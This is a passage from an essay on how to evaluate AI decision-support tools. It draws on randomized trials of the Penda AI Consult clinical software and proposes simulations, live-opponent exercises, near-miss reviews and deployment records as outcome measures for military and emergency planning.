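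A larger study of outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the software. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel.

Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw percentage was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread very differently across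 clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without AI and 90 saw one with it. But an effect that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit, and the researchers rightly conclude that the trial did not show a reduction in treatment failure.

The intermediate measures improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. However, patients with a fever were no more likely to get the right antibiotic treatment, and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not improve. These subgroups were small, but the results fit the suspicion that records improved more than care did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

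Clinicians also left much of the software's advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, and by 13% after managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The trial added no such incentives, because it was meant to test the software under routine conditions. The results of both studies therefore reflect how Penda introduced AI Consult as well as the software itself.

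Treatment failure was too rare for a trial of this size to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that doing so would take about 139,000 people. The measure also leaves out some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described an alert about a four-month-old boy's raised heart rate that led her to listen to his chest. A specialist then confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert may have mattered a great deal to the boy, but it might not have changed a count of treatment failures over 14 days.

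### Substitutes where nobody can run a trial

Military and emergency planners can't randomize wars or earthquakes, but they have four main ways to get closer to measuring outcomes than they would by counting valid plans.

#### Simulations that run to the end

Replaying a single plan tests that plan, while running a simulated battle or flood for several days also shows how decisions add up. Suppose an air base has 40 interceptor missiles, each with an 80% chance of hitting an incoming drone. An aid recommends firing two at every drone, which raises the chance of a hit to 96%. Each recommendation is sound on its own, so experts who scored the decisions one at a time could give the crew full marks. But the base runs out of missiles after 20 drones, and the enemy then sends its bombers.

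A long simulation can also test the surrogate measures. An evaluator who runs 200 battles to the end can check whether crews with faster decisions or more valid plans lost fewer aircraft. A measure that doesn't predict losses even in the simulator isn't worth collecting elsewhere.

Like the score of a single replayed plan, these results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Repeating the test with a second simulator built by another team, or with different enemy behavior, shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions. For example, an aid may help only when the enemy follows its own doctrine, which would make it a poor investment.

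#### Exercises with a live opponent

A human opponent looks for weaknesses, as a real enemy would. If an aid tends to send the nearest aircraft, an opponent who notices can draw that aircraft away with a decoy. In a flood exercise, staff can play a similar part by closing a bridge that the evacuation plan depends on.

When a military exercise is used to test a decision aid, the opponent has to be able to win. In the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy force and sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack. The organizers refloated the ships and later restricted what his force could do. An aid tested under such restrictions might look better than it is.

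Exercises are also expensive, so few are held. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of exercises won from 50% to 70%, an evaluator would need more than 90 exercises with the aid and as many without it. Finer measures, such as aircraft lost or hours a base stayed open, need fewer exercises because they record more than a win or a loss. These measures are still surrogates, but they are much closer to the outcome than a count of options is.

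#### Near-miss reviews

A near miss is an error that happened to do no harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, so there are more of them to learn from. In targeting, a near miss might be a building that someone removed from the strike list at the last check. Finding out how it got onto the list could expose an outdated record, like the one behind the strike on the school in Minab, before anyone is killed.

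Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, covering near misses and actual harm. Reviewers examined whether AI Consult had caused each problem, failed to prevent it, or could have prevented it. They could also do this for clinicians who weren't shown its advice, because it had run silently during their visits. In three of the five reports from that group, it had raised red alerts that might have averted the problem if clinicians had seen them. One of those patients died. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the clinician had missed or ignored useful alerts, and one of those patients died. The software's advice did not cause harm in any of the 12 cases.

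This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Among clinicians without the software, about 40% of all visits ended with an unresolved red alert, so about two in any five visits would be expected to have one even if the alerts were useless. The reviewers considered whether each alert was relevant, but they already knew what had gone wrong, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer. Reviews of near misses should include some ordinary cases, mixed in so that the reviewers don't know which are which.

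Near-miss reports also depend on people noticing and admitting mistakes. These reports can show how an aid fails, but not how often. No one blamed AI Consult's advice in a safety report, yet the experts in the later trial considered 4% of its red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

#### Records kept after deployment

Running an aid silently is useful for more than safety reviews. A service that introduces new software in stages, in random order, can run it silently in the units still waiting for it. The service would then have records of what the software recommended, what each crew decided and what later became known, both for units using the software and for those still waiting.

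Penda used records like these to find a problem that a survey would have missed. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians who didn't see them, so the first group was mostly not acting on them. After coaching, the share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

Korom and colleagues also checked this measure against the physicians' ratings. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the software's final color for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For diagnostic tests, the colors had no clear relation to errors. Unresolved alerts were therefore a usable proxy for treatment errors but not for poor choices of tests. Even for treatment, the measure could become less reliable once managers reported it back to clinicians, because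 a clinician can turn a red alert green by rewording a note.

Records can't replace a trial when commanders decide when to use the aid. They may use it on easy problems, or only in a crisis, and either habit would distort a comparison. Records don't solve the selective labels problem either, because nobody may ever learn whether a target left alone was a threat. An organization also can't study these decisions later if it doesn't log which ones involved the software, as the US military's answer about AI-assisted strikes showed.

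### Whether medicine is a fair guide

Officers may object that medicine is slower and more repetitive than combat. A clinic sees thousands of similar patients, while a battle staff may face a situation only once, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it and may change tactics to defeat its software.

The objection is right about the size of the effect. Reminders in clinics produced a 5.8-point improvement, but that is no reason to expect the same gain from an aid for air battle managers. An aid that works against one opponent may also stop working when the opponent adapts, so a military result goes out of date sooner than a medical one.

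The contrast is easy to overstate, though. Penda's clinicians see five or six patients an hour with a wide range of conditions, and stroke teams work under time pressure. Much military work is repetitive, including tracking aircraft, scheduling tankers and checking target files, and striking 1,000 targets in a day requires the same kind of decision many times. Evaluators can use medicine's methods for those tasks almost unchanged.

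The objection also doesn't support the claim that faster decisions and longer lists of options win battles. Medicine has clear outcomes, plentiful cases and decades of trials, yet researchers often can't tell whether better decisions helped patients. Where outcomes are harder to observe, people have even less reason to assume that an intermediate gain improves them.

Some effects may be much larger in combat, and so easier to detect. If deciding in 2 minutes instead of 16 means that aircraft take off before missiles hit the runway, the share that survive might rise from 30% to 70%, and about 25 realistic runs in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The best place to start is with decisions whose results follow within minutes, such as whether to launch an interceptor. A plan to weaken an enemy over several months is much harder to evaluate, because many other things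 will have influenced the result by the time it is known.
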